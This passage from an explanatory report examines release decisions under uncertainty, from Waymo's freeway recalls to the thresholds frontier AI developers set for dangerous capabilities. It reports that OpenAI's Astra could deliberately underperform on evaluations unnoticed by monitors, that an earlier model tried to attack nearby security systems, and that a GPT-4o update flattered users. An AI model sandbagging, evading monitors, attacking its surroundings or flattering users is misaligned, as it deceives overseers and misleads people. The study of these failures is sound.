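Waymo combines the miles from all versions, so a bad release could also go unnoticed in the total. If one version had driven 5 million of the 271.3 million miles at the human crash rate, the overall crash reduction would have been about 81 percent instead of 82. Waymo says the crash data are not meant to establish whether a release is "safe enough", which is the purpose of the review and the safety case.

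### Closed freeway lanes

The crash comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had its most serious regulatory trouble. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, first describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. Its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and freeway driving began to resume on 25 June with new software that was better at recognising construction zones.

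The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

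Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas. Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the second was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo's interim remedy for the first was to keep the cars off freeways. On 30 November, it was still working on a remedy for one of the two recalls.

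Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, but this is limited reassurance. Even if the incidents were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such an incident causes a collision would be 24 percent. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because three of the incidents happened on the same day, and cars running the same software may make the same mistake at the same closure.

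The incidents show why separate criteria are useful. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the collision rate, but it may violate the criteria for rules of the road and field safety. Release decisions based only on crashes would not account for the danger to road workers until a car hit someone.

The June software is a more direct test of the review than the crash record, because Waymo changed it specifically to prevent these incidents. Some still happened, and whether they became less frequent per mile can't be determined from the counts alone, without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the change. Waymo also hasn't published its target for such incidents, so the counts can't be used to decide whether approving the software was a false release by Waymo's own standards. California evidently judged the remaining risk unacceptable.

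An earlier fix has raised similar doubts. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' red lights were flashing or their stop arms were out. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked on 6 November 2026, because most of the reported incidents came after it. Their timing doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the period after it was long and would include more incidents even at a lower rate.

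Comparing the review's predictions with what happened afterwards would give better evidence about the review. Waymo already does this internally, using data from cars in service. It could publish the predicted and actual rates for each release, including freeway incidents without a collision, much as OpenAI did for misbehaviour in its deployment simulation study. Outsiders could then see how accurate the predictions were, but they would still need the targets to judge whether Waymo was right to approve each version.

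## How frontier AI developers and regulators handle the decision

Waymo keeps its release targets private. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish some of theirs, mostly in words instead of numbers. Their strictest rules concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* describes such an ability. Crossing one does not automatically stop a release, but the developer then has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough.

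### Thresholds written in words

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The fourth covers AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up, which Anthropic defines partly as doubling the pace of AI progress.

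For models that cross a threshold, Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet this standard alone. It commits more firmly to keeping certain protections in place and publishing a risk report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

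Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it applies the same condition during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can overrule it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

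Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. This works like a guard band. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

None of these standards gives a confidence level for a single threshold or for the whole decision. Two people could agree that a developer needs a "strong argument" while one wants 90 percent confidence and the other 99.9 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's safeguard requirements, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

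### Proof of danger and proof of safety

If a developer states no confidence level, its release decision depends heavily on what it assumes when the evidence is unclear. It may assume that a model lacks a dangerous ability until tests show that it has it, or that the model has the ability until tests show that it doesn't.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least 10 percent of a large pool of difficult laboratory-planning tasks, and it fails all 20 tasks in a random sample. The first developer treats the model as safe because the test did not prove it dangerous. The second developer cannot do so, because a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 20 tasks about 12 percent of the time. To rule out that rate at 95 percent confidence, the model would have to fail all the tasks in a random sample of 29. The failures must also reflect the model's real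 ability, not a poor prompt or a refusal to try.

Anthropic required something close to proof of safety in 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It has treated its most capable models the same way since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether the model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway. This caution does relatively little harm if the guess is wrong, because the result is unnecessary restrictions and not a cancelled release.

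Some results fit neither rule well. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Proving that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one, since a few clear successes may be enough. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. One way to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

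According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

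OpenAI released the model anyway on 3 September, after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The release decision therefore depended on proof that the safeguards worked, which is much harder to obtain than proof that the model could attack a browser.

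In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Other safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, are supposed to catch the rest. If they missed one in ten of the remaining requests, 0.85 percent of all requests would get through, but this would rise to 8.5 percent if they missed the same requests as Astra. OpenAI gave no combined figure in its announcement and would need to test the safeguards together to find one.

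OpenAI also tested whether each model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI did not report the number of trials in the announcement, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that the model did this under instruction, and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, a poor score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability if the model can hide its abilities.

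### Mythos 5.1 and the biological thresholds

Anthropic's decision to release Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 was less clear-cut, because some of the evidence suggested a dangerous ability and some did not. The company sells the same model, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1.

| Evidence | Relevant to | Amount of evidence | Level Anthropic considers notable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
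| Planning how to obtain a virus | CB-1 | Two long tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | One question set | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | CB-1 | 10 viruses or other pathogens | Success on all 10 | Success on 1 |
| Designing RNA and predicting its function | CB-2 | Eight attempts, compared with 57 people | Average above the 75th percentile of people | Above it |
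| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | 1,000 sequences, eight attempts | Average above a specialised AI model | Above it |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Both | Three chemistry experts and a biology panel | 4 means help at the level of a world-leading expert | No rating of 4 |

Mythos 5.1 had mixed results on the CB-1 tests. It passed the marks for the virology tasks and questions but fell far short on DNA design. One of the virology scores was only 0.01 above its mark, which means little without knowing how much the score varies between runs. Small changes to a test can shift scores by more than this. When Anthropic updated the software for the image questions, the score of the earlier Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and that of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order.

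Anthropic also doubts the DNA test. Its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, and the company plans to drop it. These doubts did not affect the decision because Anthropic was already treating the model as having CB-1 abilities.

It was harder to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. The model exceeded the marks on both automated tests, and in one of its eight RNA attempts it predicted the sequences' function better than the best of the 57 people. But Anthropic regards these skills as "necessary but insufficient" for designing a weapon. The high scores therefore did not establish whether the model had reached CB-2, although a low score would have been good evidence that it had not.

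The final judgement depended mainly on people who had worked with the model. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4.

Three experts are too few to rule out that many others would give the model a 4. If the three were a random sample of chemistry experts, the 95 percent upper bound on the share who would do so would be 63 percent.

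In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an invented pathogen. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise.

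With five teams, however, the exercise could not have shown a significant difference at the 5 percent level. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that ranking would occur by chance one time in ten. So the similar scores don't show that generalists with the model are as good as specialists. But they make it harder to claim that the model cannot replace a specialist, which the developer has to support under a proof-of-safety rule.

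Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 because reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, failed to challenge bad plans, sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, and presented guesses as confident estimates. The company holds this judgment "with some uncertainty", partly because the reviewers used a version without the usual refusals, which may have made some of these faults worse. In June, Anthropic had called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

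As a margin of safety, Anthropic applied the same extra restrictions on biological research to Mythos 5.1 as it had to Mythos 5. These restrictions reduce the harm if the CB-2 judgement is wrong. The judgement is plausible because different groups of reviewers noticed similar faults, but the evidence could not support a claim of 95 percent confidence.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, raised the same problem in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no plan produced in a similar exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the verdict.

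### A measured value near two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, but this did not prevent a disagreement. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, provided it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the change. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross this threshold, because it had seen no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" and the model was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers.

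METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

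Both ranges extend from well below 2 to well above it, so a developer that required proof of danger would say that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, while one that required proof of safety would act as if it had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold.

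Comparing a single estimate with the threshold would hide this uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to matter with this much uncertainty.

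The verdict also depends on how one reads the threshold. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has exactly doubled, AI alone would account for a speed-up by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit. This meets the policy's wording, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling. The phrase in the September system card could be read more strictly, as requiring AI to double the pace by itself, and this speed-up would not meet that test.

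In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outsiders cannot easily resolve this question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it warned that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

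### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Judgement can also go wrong when testers notice a problem that no release criterion covers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well on standard tests, and users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the good results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

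A larger user trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the update, and people often like flattery. The testers had a different concern, and OpenAI let good results on other measures outweigh it, as can happen with a weighted score.

OpenAI then began to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. A tester's concern can now block a release, as a failed test would under an all-must-pass rule. OpenAI's deployment simulation has since let it estimate how often some related problems would occur in real use.

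### Reasons for relying on judgement

Developers have good reasons not to make release decisions by formula. Anthropic says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a future model has crossed a threshold. Tests also become useless as models improve. Anthropic did not run its older automated research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. In biology, it argues that short tests can miss general improvements that make research more productive, and that even experts struggle to get the most out of a model.

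These are reasons to include expert judgement in the evidence, but a developer can still decide in advance how to use it. For example, suppose at least a quarter of qualified experts would give the top rating to a model with CB-2 abilities. If 11 independent experts test a model and none gives it the top rating, the developer can rule out CB-2 abilities at 95 percent confidence, because a model with those abilities would get this result at most about 4 percent of the time (0.75 to the 11th power). The figure of a quarter is a judgement, and the experts would have to know how to get good work out of the model. But outsiders could see the rule before the test and check whether the developer followed it.

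The AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, also calls for clearer rules. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Future of Life Institute says that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. It urges Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk, and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

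Numerical thresholds would make decisions easier to check, but the dispute over the doubling of AI progress shows that the developer also has to say how it will measure the quantity and what it will do if the uncertainty range includes the threshold. The Index's grades are also hard to check. They are averages of the reviewers' scores, but the reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are secret, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

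Better reporting would help even if decisions still rest on judgement. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. Developers would explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. Anthropic's September system card does some of this by giving a notable level for each automated test and explaining why good scores did not settle the CB-2 question.

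### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act comes closest to using statistical language. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose. The Act does not define "probabilistic thresholds" or set a confidence level. A company could take the term to mean a maximum failure rate, a required level of confidence, or both. A criterion such as "a failure rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence" would cover all three readings.

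Under the Act's original timetable, this duty was to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 9 does not govern the release of general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. Developers of these models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable levels of risk, decide which levels are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

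The code also calls for a safety margin. The margin must allow for possible improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Developers can also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. For example, if Anthropic had applied a margin by lowering its doubling threshold to 1.5, METR's central estimate would have triggered action, but the estimate of 1.4 that included other companies' models would not have.

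The code leans towards requiring proof of safety, because the developer must conclude that the risk is acceptable before going ahead. But it lets the developer choose how confident to be in that conclusion.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

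In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will find it easier to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised than whether its argument for a release was "strong".
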